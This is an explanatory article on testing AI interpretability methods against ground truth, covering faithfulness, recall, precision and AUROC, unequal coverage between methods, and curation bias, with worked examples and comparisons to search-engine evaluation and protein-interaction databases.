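# Ground truth for testing AI interpretability methods, and the bias of curated benchmarks

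## What it means to test an interpretability method against ground truth

A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples. An automatic training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its outputs are close to the desired ones. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability does this by examining the network's internal parts and how each affects the output. An interpretability method is a procedure that reports which parts of a network matter for some behaviour, or what each part does.

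Such a report can be wrong, and it is hard to check. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and need not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small network that learned to use a Fourier transform to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Researchers understood that strategy only in retrospect, so nobody could have written it down beforehand as the right answer. Researchers can inspect all of a network's parameters, but the parameters aren't labeled with what they do.

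Ground truth is the list of correct answers that researchers score a method's output against. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) state in *INTERPBENCH* that a procedure for checking explanations is valid only if it distinguishes true explanations from false ones, but nobody knows the true explanations for the models researchers care about.

### Components and what methods report about them

A component is any part of a network that a method can examine. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the usual components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks of artificial neurons, which transform the information at each position. The previous-token head, for example, is an attention head that copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next position. A connection between any two of these components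 also counts as a component.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It re-expresses the original network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature. A feature might be active almost only on text about borzois, a breed of dog.

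A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one task. The standard small example is a circuit for continuing repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should continue with C. A previous-token head copies information about the first B to the position of C. A later head, called the induction head, uses this information at the second B to find C and raise its score as the next token.

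Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activity to see how the model's output changes. For example, a researcher could set the previous-token head's activity to zero and check whether the model still continues with C. Activation patching is a more selective version that replaces a component's activity with its activity on a different input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of France is" and inserts activity from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information about the country. The experiment cannot identify components that handle what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

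Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result of patching as a score for each component:

score = M(original run) − M(patched run)

Here M is a measure of performance, often the margin by which the model rates the right answer above a wrong one. If the margin falls from 3 to 1 after patching, the component scores 2. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Faster methods estimate the scores from gradients. Edge attribution patching, for example, covers all connections with two forward passes and one backward pass. Many methods therefore produce a table of component scores, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring entries as the circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a public competition between such methods, which accepted both score tables and circuits as entries.

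Other methods output text, typically a short description of what a neuron responds to. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran sanity checks on common metrics for scoring these descriptions and found that many gave the same score after massive changes to the concept labels. A high score on such a metric is poor evidence that the description is correct.

### Faithfulness, a test without an answer key

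Researchers who have a circuit and no list of correct answers usually fall back on faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compute it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is again the margin between two answers and "empty" is the model with all its components ablated. Suppose that the margin is 3 for the full model, −1 for the empty one (it now rates the wrong answer higher) and 2 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

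A large circuit can easily get a high faithfulness score, since the whole network has a faithfulness of exactly 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them, and combine the results. Redundancy is a harder problem. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours run over several parallel pathways, so a circuit can reproduce most of the behaviour and still omit components that take part in it. Because faithfulness only measures whether a set of components is enough to reproduce the behaviour, checking that it is the right set requires a list of the components that take part.

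### Recall, precision and AUROC on ten heads

Take a toy network with ten attention heads, of which heads 1, 2 and 3 are relevant to some task and the other seven are not. A method gives every head a score:

| Head | Relevant? | Method's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 |
| 4 | no | 0.80 |
| 2 | yes | 0.70 |
| 5 | no | 0.50 |
| 6 | no | 0.40 |
| 3 | yes | 0.30 |
| 7 | no | 0.20 |
| 8 | no | 0.15 |
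| 9 | no | 0.10 |
| 10 | no | 0.05 |

Suppose the researcher treats the four highest-scoring heads (1, 4, 2 and 5) as the method's findings. Recall is the share of true components that the method finds, here two out of three, or 0.67. Precision is the share of its findings that are true components, here two out of four, or 0.50. Both depend on how many heads the researcher counts as findings. Counting only head 1 gives perfect precision but lowers recall to 0.33, while counting the top six gives perfect recall and a precision of 0.50.

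AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cutoff. It is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen relevant component above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Three relevant and seven irrelevant heads make 21 pairs. Head 1 outscores all seven irrelevant heads, head 2 outscores six and head 3 outscores four, which gives 17 pairs out of 21, or 0.81. Random scores would give an average AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

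In large networks, AUROC can make a method look better than it is. If a method ranks 30 of 1,000 irrelevant heads above all three relevant ones, and the rest below them, its AUROC is 0.97. But finding all three relevant heads means taking the top 33, of which 9% are relevant.

All of these measures require ground truth, and they need not agree with faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues report AUROC for a single model, which they trained to contain a known circuit. On that model, exact patching of each connection scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of random scores, while the best gradient-based estimate scored 0.81. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with no known correct circuit, exact patching did best on a measure of distance from perfect faithfulness, but only narrowly, with a distance of 0.02 against 0.03 for the runners-up. Both the network and the measure differed between the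 two results, so the reversal does not discredit either measure. Mueller and colleagues also had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests connections one at a time, which may poorly predict what happens when many are removed at once. Still, a reader who saw only one of the results would rank the methods differently from a reader who saw only the other.

### Where the correct answers come from

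Researchers can obtain a list of correct answers in several ways. They can build a model that contains a chosen mechanism, as with the Tracr compiler and the InterpBench models. They can use a published circuit that others worked out by hand, such as the one in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification (completing "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"). They can take experts' written explanations of what each component does and check whether an automated system reaches the same ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) did this with six published analyses. If the model's subject has its own reference works, researchers can look up the answers there. For a model of gene activity, for example, they can use a database that records which genes regulate which. They can also measure the effect of every component directly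 and treat the measurements as the answers.

Direct measurement is the ground truth closest to the model, and the evaluation protocol that Barez and colleagues recommend scores methods against measured intervention effects. But these effects depend on what the researcher replaces a component with. Gupta and colleagues observe that different ways of ablating a network give different results, and Mueller and colleagues observe that the choice of alternative input largely defines the task under study. Even a complete set of measurements therefore covers only one kind of intervention. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all, since one circuit may have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail. That doubt applies more to descriptions in words than to a measured effect, which is a fact about the network once the intervention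 is fixed.

### Truth to the model and agreement with people

Some of these lists record what the model does, and others record what people think it does. The two are easy to confuse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. (Their "faithful" is broader than the faithfulness of a circuit, which is a specific number.) They argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people cannot tell whether an explanation is true of a model. If they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation.

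Usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

The difference shows up whenever a model solves a task in an unexpected way. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A method that highlights the fingers has explained such a model correctly, but it would be marked wrong if the expected answer were the fish. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the same distinction between the features that determine the correct label in the data and the features that influence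 the model's prediction. It uses the latter as its ground truth, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

People also readily find meaning where there may be none. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which annotators looked at the inputs that most strongly activated a given direction in the language model BERT. The annotators gave the direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the inputs came from, and each reading looked convincing on its own. One remedy is to require that a method help predict the model's behaviour. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark built on models with a known decision tree, credits a method only if it improves predictions on new inputs beyond what questioning the model from the outside achieves.

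Agreement with human judgment is still some evidence that a method works. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies most strongly to labels that annotators write based on how they think a task should be done. A published circuit is usually also supported by ablations, so a method that recovers it agrees with experimental evidence as well as expert opinion. But researchers chose which heads to ablate and which results to report, and those choices affect what is on the published list even if every entry is correct.

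### Two ways to rank methods wrongly

The first problem is unequal coverage. A method's coverage is the set of components to which researchers applied it, and it often differs between methods. In the MIB comparison, exact patching was too slow for the larger models, so their components have no exact scores. Barez and colleagues complain that published work may leave out coverage statistics. In the toy network, suppose that researchers ran method A on heads 1 to 5 and method B on all ten. Method A has two irrelevant heads to separate from the relevant ones and method B has seven, so a difference in their AUROC may come entirely from which heads were tested.

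The other problem is curation bias, which is a distortion in the list itself. Part of it is inspection bias: a list compiled from the literature can include only components that somebody has examined, and researchers examine some components far more than others. Selective publication and the curators' own choices add to the distortion. If nobody had ever examined head 3, for example, the list would contain only heads 1 and 2, and a method's correct high score for head 3 would count as a false finding.

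## Comparing methods only on the components both were applied to

Applying two methods to different sets of components can distort a comparison between them, even when the ground truth is complete and correct. This can happen because one method is too slow to run on every component, or because a researcher traces only the SAE features that already have annotations. Anyone comparing the results must then decide how to treat the components that one method never scored.

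### "Not examined" and "examined and found irrelevant"

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head and the model's output doesn't change. The resulting score of zero is evidence that the head is irrelevant to the task. If the researcher never ablated the head, the researcher has no evidence about it. The two cases can look the same in the results. A list of the components a method found omits the head in both cases, and a score table initialized to zero shows a zero for it in both.

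If an evaluator counts both rejected and untested components as negative, the method with smaller coverage looks worse on recall but better on false positive rate (the share of irrelevant components that a method flags as relevant). Each relevant component it did not test counts as a miss, and each irrelevant one counts as a correct rejection.

Giving unscored components the lowest possible score can also lower a method's AUROC. Suppose a model has 100 components, 20 of them relevant, and researchers ran a method on only 40, including 10 relevant ones. If the method ranks those 40 perfectly, its AUROC on them is 1. Once the other 60 get the lowest score, the 10 relevant ones among them rank below the 30 irrelevant components that the method scored, and tie with the 50 irrelevant ones that it didn't. With ties counting as half, the AUROC over all 100 components is 0.66.

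### A worked example with 100 components

Suppose researchers ran method A on all 100 components of this model, and it found 12 of the 20 relevant ones. They ran method B on only 40 components, 10 of which are relevant, and it found 8 of those 10. Six of method A's 12 hits are among the same 40 components.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Components covered | 100 | 40 |
| Relevant components covered | 20 | 10 |
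| Relevant components found | 12 | 8 |
| Recall over all 20 relevant components | 60% | 40% |
| Recall over the 10 shared relevant components | 60% | 80% |

Method A leads on the full list, but 10 of method B's 12 misses there are components that nobody ran it on. Method B leads when the comparison includes only the components both methods were applied to.

The false positive rate is biased in the opposite direction. If each method wrongly flags a tenth of the irrelevant components it examines, method A flags 8 and method B flags 3. Dividing both numbers by all 80 irrelevant components gives rates of 10% and just under 4%. Method B seems less prone to false positives only because it never examined 50 of those components.

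### How to make the comparison

1. **Record coverage.** For every component, note whether the method scored it, examined it and returned nothing, or never ran on it. A run that crashes or times out belongs with the components that the method never examined.

2. **Convert the outputs to a common unit**, such as the head, the edge (connection) or the feature. This needs a rule, and the rule can favour one method. Suppose method A scores edges, method B scores heads, and a head counts as found if any of its edges is found. A method that flags 1% of edges at random would then find 63% of the heads that have 100 edges each. The evaluator should fix the rule before looking at the results and put a random baseline through the same conversion.

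3. **Take the intersection**, keeping only the components that every method in the comparison examined.

4. **Recompute thresholds and baselines on the shared components.** Suppose method A flags its 20 highest-scoring components, 9 of which are among the shared 40, while method B flags 14 of the 40. Method B may find more relevant components just because it flags more. If method A also flags 14, and its five extra components include two relevant ones, both methods find 8 and the difference disappears. Scoring at several sizes, as Mueller and colleagues do with circuits, makes the result less dependent on one cutoff. The chance level changes as well. A random choice of components has a precision of 20% in the full model and 25% in the shared set.

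5. **Use a paired test.** Both methods have now faced the same components, so only the components on which they disagree can separate them. McNemar's test counts the relevant components that only method A found and those that only method B found, and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce such a lopsided split. If the methods produce a continuous score for each component, a paired t-test on the differences does a similar job.

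6. **Report coverage beside the score.** For method B, that means a recall of 80% on 40 of the 100 components.

The choice of threshold had a visible effect when Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons with SAE features as stores of factual knowledge in two Gemma-2 language models. They selected the neurons or features most closely tied to a fact, set them to zero and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. When they selected units with an activation threshold, the best features lowered the probability about 1.9 times as much as neurons did. When they removed a single top-ranked unit of each kind instead, the ratio was about 3. A threshold picks different numbers of units, and one fact can activate 20 or more neurons, so the neurons had the advantage of numbers in the first comparison. (The single-unit test also used smaller samples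 of facts, which may explain some of the change.)

Chen and colleagues also measured how well a language model could predict each unit's activity. They noted that the same imbalance would lower the neurons' average score, because the group of neurons was larger, so they scored units one at a time, in order of activation. The features still scored higher, at about 0.7 for the most active features and below 0.4 for the most active neurons.

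### Problems with the shared set

The shared components are the ones the narrower method could handle, and they may be the easy part of the model. Method B's recall of 80% was measured on only 40 components. The other 60 contain 10 relevant ones. Method B might find none or all of those 10, so its recall over the whole model could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. It would need to find at least five of them to beat method A.

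Method A's results provide a partial check on whether the shared set is easier, because the method covers both parts of the model. It found 6 of the 10 relevant components inside the shared set and 6 of the 10 outside, so the shared set is no easier for method A. Finding 9 inside and 3 outside would have suggested that it was. Equal results don't rule out a biased comparison, since the 40 shared components could be easy for method B alone, especially if its developers designed it for that part of the network.

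Ten relevant components are also too few to show that one method is better. If method B found all six that method A found and two more, the methods would disagree on only two components. Both disagreements would favour the same method half of the time even if the methods were equally good (p = 0.5). Any other pattern of overlap gives a higher p-value. If the recalls stayed at 60% and 80%, p would fall below 0.05 with 30 shared relevant components if method B still found everything method A found, and with about 70 if their findings overlapped as little as possible. Real networks probably need more, because components that work together aren't independent tests of a method.

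With three or more methods, the pairwise results can contradict each other. Suppose a model has three groups of ten relevant components and researchers apply each method to two of the groups:

| | Method A finds | Method B finds | Method C finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 | 5 | not applied |
| Group 2 | not applied | 8 | 5 |
| Group 3 | 5 | not applied | 8 |

When each pair of methods is compared on the components both cover, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every method found 13 of the 20 relevant components it examined, so none did better overall. An evaluator can avoid such cycles by using only components that all the methods cover, but these three have none in common. Adding a method to a comparison can shrink the shared set but never enlarge it, and one method that covers few components can leave too few to compare the others.

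### Full coverage, bounds and equal budgets

Running every method on every component removes the problem and is the best choice when feasible. Otherwise, the next best is to draw a random sample of components in advance and run every method on it. The results then estimate performance on the whole model, with a sampling error that the evaluator can calculate. A shared set that depends on which components one method could handle doesn't guarantee this.

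Components need not all have the same chance of being sampled. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a description of a neuron correlates with the neuron's activity over a whole image dataset. The paper estimates that paying three people to label every image would cost about $600 for a single neuron and description. Most concepts are rare, so a small uniform sample may contain no examples at all. The researchers therefore gave images that seemed likely to matter a higher chance of selection, then weighted each image to correct for this. This reached similar accuracy with about 30 times fewer labels. An evaluator could sample components in the same way, as long as every component has a known chance of selection above zero.

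Another option is to report the best and worst cases. Method B's range of 40% to 90% includes method A's 60%, so we can't rank the two methods from these bounds. The bounds become useful when a method was applied to nearly all the relevant components. If method B had been applied to 18 of the 20 and found 15, its recall over the whole model would be between 75% and 85%, which is above method A's regardless of the other two.

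Researchers can also give every method the same amount of computing time. Suppose method B takes 2.5 times as much computing time per component as method A, so that a researcher can apply method A to 100 components or method B to 40. In that time, the researcher gets 12 relevant components from method A and 8 from method B. The original comparison of 60% with 40% is then the right one for somebody choosing a tool with that much computing time, but it isn't evidence that method A judges individual components better. The result also depends on the amount of computing time, on which 40 components the researcher picks, and on whether the total includes setup such as training an SAE.

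### How search engine researchers handle missing judgments

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked on a closely related problem for decades. Their test collections contain documents, search topics and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. The Cranfield experiments of the 1960s had complete judgments for 1,400 documents. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) reports that by then an average collection at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) had about 800,000 documents. For each topic, assessors judged only a pool of 1,000 to 2,000 documents, at most 0.25% of the collection, taken from the results of several dozen search runs.

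Here, part of the answer key is missing, whereas in the example with methods A and B, part of a method's output was missing. In both cases, the evaluator can either count a gap as a negative or leave it out.

Standard measures counted unjudged documents as irrelevant. Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure called bpref that uses only judged documents:

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n/R)

Here R is the number of documents that assessors judged relevant. The sum runs over the relevant documents that the system retrieved, and n is the number of documents judged irrelevant that the system ranked above the relevant one, capped at R. Suppose a system returns four documents in the order unjudged, relevant, unjudged, relevant, and no other relevant documents are known. Average precision, a standard measure, averages the precision at each relevant document. If unjudged documents count as irrelevant, it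 is (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.5. Bpref is 1, because no document judged irrelevant ranks above a relevant one.

Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by deleting judgments at random from three TREC collections and checking whether the ranking of the search systems changed. They treated two rankings as equivalent if their Kendall correlation was above 0.9, where identical rankings score 1 and random ones average 0. Bpref met this standard until half the judgments were gone in the noisiest collection and until three quarters were gone in another. In 2007 Tetsuya Sakai reported better results with a simpler method, which deletes the unjudged documents from each ranking and applies the usual measures to this "condensed list".

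Random deletion is a mild test, however, because real gaps aren't random. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, describe pooling as inherently biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool. Buckley and Voorhees had already warned that a good system of a new kind might break bpref's assumption that relevant and irrelevant documents at a given rank are equally likely to have been judged. Sakai (2009), in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, tested more realistic gaps by reducing the number of systems and documents in the pool. Under those conditions, measures computed on condensed lists were no longer necessarily better than the original measures.

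*Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues, 2023) examines three neural search systems that retrieved many unjudged documents from TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the coronavirus. Other researchers had since judged those documents, so the correct scores were available. The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results.

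| System | Unjudged share of top ten | Unjudged counted as irrelevant | Unjudged removed | After full judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22.4% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17.2% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41.0% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.555 |
| Best original TREC run | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant placed ANCE below the best TREC run, although ANCE was better. Removing them placed TAS-B above that run, although TAS-B was much worse. In simulations on two large web collections, removing unjudged documents ranked systems less accurately than counting them as irrelevant on one collection and more accurately on the other.

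Fröbe and colleagues proposed filling each gap many times with random relevance labels, drawn in proportion to the labels in the pool and in the system's own results. The most likely score correctly ranked all three systems above or below the best TREC run. They also tried ranking two systems only when one system's entire range of scores, from worst case to best case, lay above or below the other's score. On one of the web collections, 99.8% of the rankings this method produced were correct, but it recovered only 55% of the true rankings.

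Coverage gaps in interpretability are probably more like the biased gaps than the random ones. Researchers skip components because of cost or because a method works poorly on them, and either reason may be related to how well the method would have done there. Scoring only the shared components avoids penalising method B for components it was never applied to, but it can make method B look better than it is, as condensed lists did for TAS-B.

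### Neurons that a method leaves without a label

Some methods return no label for some of the neurons they examine. Network Dissection, an early method for image models, compares the regions of each image where a neuron is active with the regions that annotators marked as showing a concept, such as a dog. It divides the area where these regions overlap by the total area they cover together. According to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a neuron gets a concept only if this ratio exceeds 0.04. A neuron that responds to something outside the annotated concepts may therefore get no label.

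Other methods always produce a label. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) gives each neuron the concept that best fits its activity. It doesn't need annotated images because it uses CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a piece of text. When *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) applied CLIP-Dissect to a layer of 64 neurons, the method gave every neuron a label but used only 22 different labels. Labeling every neuron doesn't mean that every label is informative.

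*From Colors to Classes* (2025), a study of how concepts emerge in image models, added a similarity threshold to CLIP-Dissect and analysed only the neurons whose labels passed it. For one model, that left about 309 neurons. Dropping doubtful labels makes sense when studying what networks represent, but when comparing methods it would reward a method for labelling only the easy cases.

Suppose methods P and Q are both applied to the same 100 neurons. P labels all 100 and gets 60 right, while Q labels 40 and gets 32 right. Q's accuracy is 80% and P's is 60%. But P might be right about 34 of the 40 neurons that Q labelled, or 85%, because those neurons are the easy ones. Comparing the methods on those 40 removes this difference in difficulty, but Q's coverage should still be calculated over all 100 neurons, since Q was applied to all of them. A fair report would give Q's accuracy together with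 the share of neurons it labelled. It could also drop P's 60 least certain labels and compare the methods at 40 labels each.

Published averages don't always cover the same neurons. In one comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues averaged the scores of most methods over all 2,048 or 3,072 neurons. For MAIA, in which a language model runs its own experiments on a neuron, they used 100 random neurons, and for Clustered Compositional Explanations they used subsets of 1,420, 984 and 422. MAIA's small sample makes its average noisier but doesn't bias it, because the neurons were chosen at random. The averages for the other subsets are comparable with the rest only if those neurons were no easier or harder to explain than the others. Most of the methods had explanations for every neuron, so averaging their scores over the same subsets would show whether this was so.

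### Ranking neuron methods by agreement

Some researchers have compared methods without any ground truth. In 2023, the usual way to test a method that ranks neurons by their relevance to a concept was to train a classifier on the neurons it ranked highest and measure the accuracy. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, showed that high accuracy on this test is weak evidence for a ranking. On a part-of-speech task, a classifier trained on 100 random BERT neurons reached an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the best method. The test also favoured methods that also train a classifier to rank neurons.

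Fan and colleagues considered it impractical to create correct labels for neurons, so they scored each of six methods by how closely it agreed with the other five. All six methods ranked the same 768 neurons in a layer, so their coverage was equal. But the researchers kept only the top 10, 30 or 50 neurons from each method, to avoid noise from neurons unrelated to the concept. The shortened lists contained different neurons, so the researchers could not use ordinary rank correlation, which requires both lists to contain the same items. Instead, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one, and averaged the result over the other five methods. A second measure compared each list with a combined ranking, in which neurons near the top of several lists received more votes.

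Probeless, which compares a neuron's average activity on words with and without the concept, came first on both measures. Its average overlap with the other methods was 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the lowest-scoring method and 0.02 for random lists. The paper's headline finding that methods share over 60% of their top neurons applies to the closest pairs. Probeless shared up to 66% with LCA, a classifier method, but Ridge, another classifier method, shared at most 29% with any other method.

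Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are correct. Three of the six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in how they penalise large weights, and one of these, LCA, combines the penalties of the other two. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" that lowers a new method's score, and that a method which discovered entirely different neurons would score badly. The high score for Probeless is some evidence against the lobby explanation, because Probeless trains no classifier. But all six methods look for an association between a neuron's activity and a concept. None of them ablates neurons, so they could all agree on neurons that the model doesn't use.

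Later studies have relied more on measurements of the neurons themselves. Chen and colleagues ablated the units they were comparing. Oikarinen and colleagues checked descriptions against a neuron's activity on all kinds of images, because earlier studies had shown raters only the images that activated it most. They used correlation because it passes the sanity checks they had developed in earlier work on evaluation metrics. The best descriptions overall came from Linear Explanations, a method that describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat. It did better than newer methods based on large language models, and its score did not depend on whether those methods agreed with it.

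## How inspection bias enters a list compiled from the literature

Two methods that cover exactly the same components can still be ranked in the wrong order if the list of correct answers favours one of them. A list compiled from published findings favours the method that is better at finding the components researchers examine most.

### How a component gets onto a list

A relevant component can appear on a curated list only if somebody examined it, the experiment picked up its effect and the researchers published the result. The chance that it appears there is therefore

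P(listed) = P(examined) × P(detected and published, once examined)

If researchers examine half of the relevant heads in a model, and detect and publish the roles of 80% of those, the list contains 40% of the relevant heads.

Singer, Radinsky and Horvitz (2020), in *On Biases of Attention in Scientific Discovery*, use a similar factorisation for interactions between proteins. Proteins do much of their work by binding to each other, and biologists keep large databases of the pairs they have confirmed. For any two proteins,

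P(confirmed) = P(found to interact | checked) × P(checked)

P(checked) = P(attention) × P(tools)

"Attention" means scientists want to test the pair, and "tools" means they have the equipment and materials to do so. In interpretability, the tools might include an SAE trained on the model, or enough computing time to patch every connection. Singer and colleagues put the number of possible human protein pairs at nearly half a billion, of which biologists had confirmed about 300,000.

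Compiling the list adds another step. *Literature curation of protein interactions* (Turinsky, Razick and colleagues, 2010) points out that databases can record different data from the same paper, and measures how far nine major databases agreed on 15,471 publications. Inspection bias is the part of curation bias that comes from P(examined), and the later steps produce the rest.

### A worked example with 100 relevant components

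Take a new pair of methods, A and B, and a model with 100 relevant components. Researchers have studied 40 of these heavily and the other 60 very little. Assume that researchers detect and publish every relevant component they examine, and that within each group, a method does equally well on examined and unexamined components. The fractions in the table are averages.

| | Well studied | Little studied | Total |
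|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant components | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Chance of examination | 80% | 10% | |
| Components on the list | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Method A finds | 90%, or 36 | 20%, or 12 | 48 |
| Method B finds | 50%, or 20 | 70%, or 42 | 62 |
| Method A finds, among those listed | 28.8 | 1.2 | 30 |
| Method B finds, among those listed | 16 | 4.2 | 20.2 |

An evaluator who has only the list divides 30 and 20.2 by 38 and gets a recall of 79% for method A and 53% for method B. The true figures are 48% and 62%. Method B is better, but method A scores much higher on the list because most of the list comes from the group where method A does well.

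Measured precision also falls. Suppose that neither method flags any irrelevant components, so both have a true precision of 100%. Method B flags 62 components, but only about 20 are on the list, so its measured precision is 33%, compared with 63% for method A. The other 42 or so are real discoveries, but the evaluator scores them as errors. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) describes the same effect in research on which genes regulate which, where the reference networks are incomplete and favour well-studied regulators. One such reference is TRRUST, a database of gene regulation compiled from the literature.

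Weighting each listed component by the inverse of its chance of being examined restores the true figures. Each well-studied component counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 components and each little-studied one as 1/0.1 = 10, so the 38 listed components represent 32 × 1.25 + 6 × 10 = 100. Method A's hits add up to 28.8 × 1.25 + 1.2 × 10 = 48, and method B's to 16 × 1.25 + 4.2 × 10 = 62. These totals match the number of components each method flagged, so the estimated precision returns to 100%. The evaluator still can't tell which of the unlisted findings are real.

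### When the bias does no harm

A list can be incomplete without being biased. If researchers had examined 38% of both groups, the list would still contain 38 components, about 15 of them well studied and 23 little studied. Measured recall would then be 48% for method A and 62% for method B, which are the correct values. Measured precision would be far too low, at 38%, but equally so for both methods.

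The size of the error depends on whether a method tends to find the same components that researchers tend to examine:

measured recall − true recall = Cov(e, f) / mean(e)

Here e is the chance that researchers examined a component, f is the chance that the method finds it, and the covariance and mean are taken over all relevant components. In the example, the mean of e is 0.38. Method A's covariance of 0.118 raises its recall by 31 percentage points, and Method B's covariance of −0.034 lowers its recall by 9 points.

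The error disappears if a method finds the same share of components in both groups. The ranking is also correct if one method is better in both groups. If method A had found 90% of the well-studied components and 75% of the little-studied ones, it would have scored higher than method B on any mixture of the two. The list is also a fair test of how methods perform on well-studied components alone.

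There is some reason to expect a positive covariance in interpretability. If researchers use activation patching to decide which heads to study closely, the published circuits will contain heads that patching detects, and methods that approximate patching will have an advantage. For the same reason, the pools of judged documents at TREC favoured the search systems that contributed to them. Circuit researchers have also concentrated on a few tasks, such as indirect object identification.

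Restricting a comparison to components that both methods cover doesn't remove the bias. In the example, both methods were applied to all 100 components, and the evaluator still gets 79% and 53%. The restriction makes the methods' coverage equal but doesn't change which components researchers chose to examine. It can increase the bias if the shared set is mostly familiar components. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) compares studying only annotated SAE features to the "study bias" of network biology.

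### Evidence from protein interactions

Biologists encountered this problem well before interpretability researchers did. They have also measured it in more detail, because they can test protein pairs systematically and compare the results with the literature.

Proteins with more publications tend to have more recorded partners in interaction databases. *Positive Selection and Centrality in the Yeast and Fly Protein-Protein Interaction Networks* reports rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.55 in two networks. *A Multi-Method Approach for Proteomic Network Inference in 11 Human Cancers* scored methods for inferring protein networks against a curated database. It cites a correlation of 0.77 and cautions readers to interpret its scores with that in mind. However, *Capturing variation impact on molecular interactions in the IMEx Consortium mutations data* found only a slight positive correlation in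 a curated set of mutations.

A correlation can't prove that the lists are biased, because proteins with many partners may simply attract more research. The obvious check is to divide the number of interactions found by the number of pairs tested. Cusick, Yu and colleagues (2009) explain in *Literature-curated protein interaction datasets* why this is impossible for a curated list. Biologists running a planned screen know which pairs they tested, but papers about individual proteins almost never report the pairs that failed to bind, so nobody knows how many pairs were tested. Cusick and colleagues call the completeness of curated lists "inestimable".

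As a substitute, they compared three databases of yeast interactions that should have drawn on much the same literature. The overlap was surprisingly small, even for interactions reported in two or more papers, mainly because the databases had covered different papers. Missing entries can therefore come from the curators as well as the experimenters.

Rolland, Taşan and colleagues (2014), in *A proteome-scale map of the human interactome network*, addressed the missing negatives by running a systematic screen and comparing it with the literature. They first collected about 33,000 interactions from seven databases and kept the 11,045 that had more than one piece of evidence. When they ordered all proteins by number of publications, these interactions formed a "dense zone" among well-studied proteins and left a large, sparsely filled zone among the rest. The sparse zone could mean that little-studied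 proteins have few partners, or that few people had looked for them.

The screen tested all pairs of proteins from about 13,000 genes with the yeast two-hybrid assay, in which a yeast cell grows only if the two tested proteins bind. Rolland and colleagues screened the whole set twice, retested each candidate four times and kept pairs that were positive at least three times. This gave 13,944 interactions among 4,303 proteins. The interactions were spread evenly across well-studied and little-studied proteins, and they involved more than 2,000 proteins absent from the literature map.

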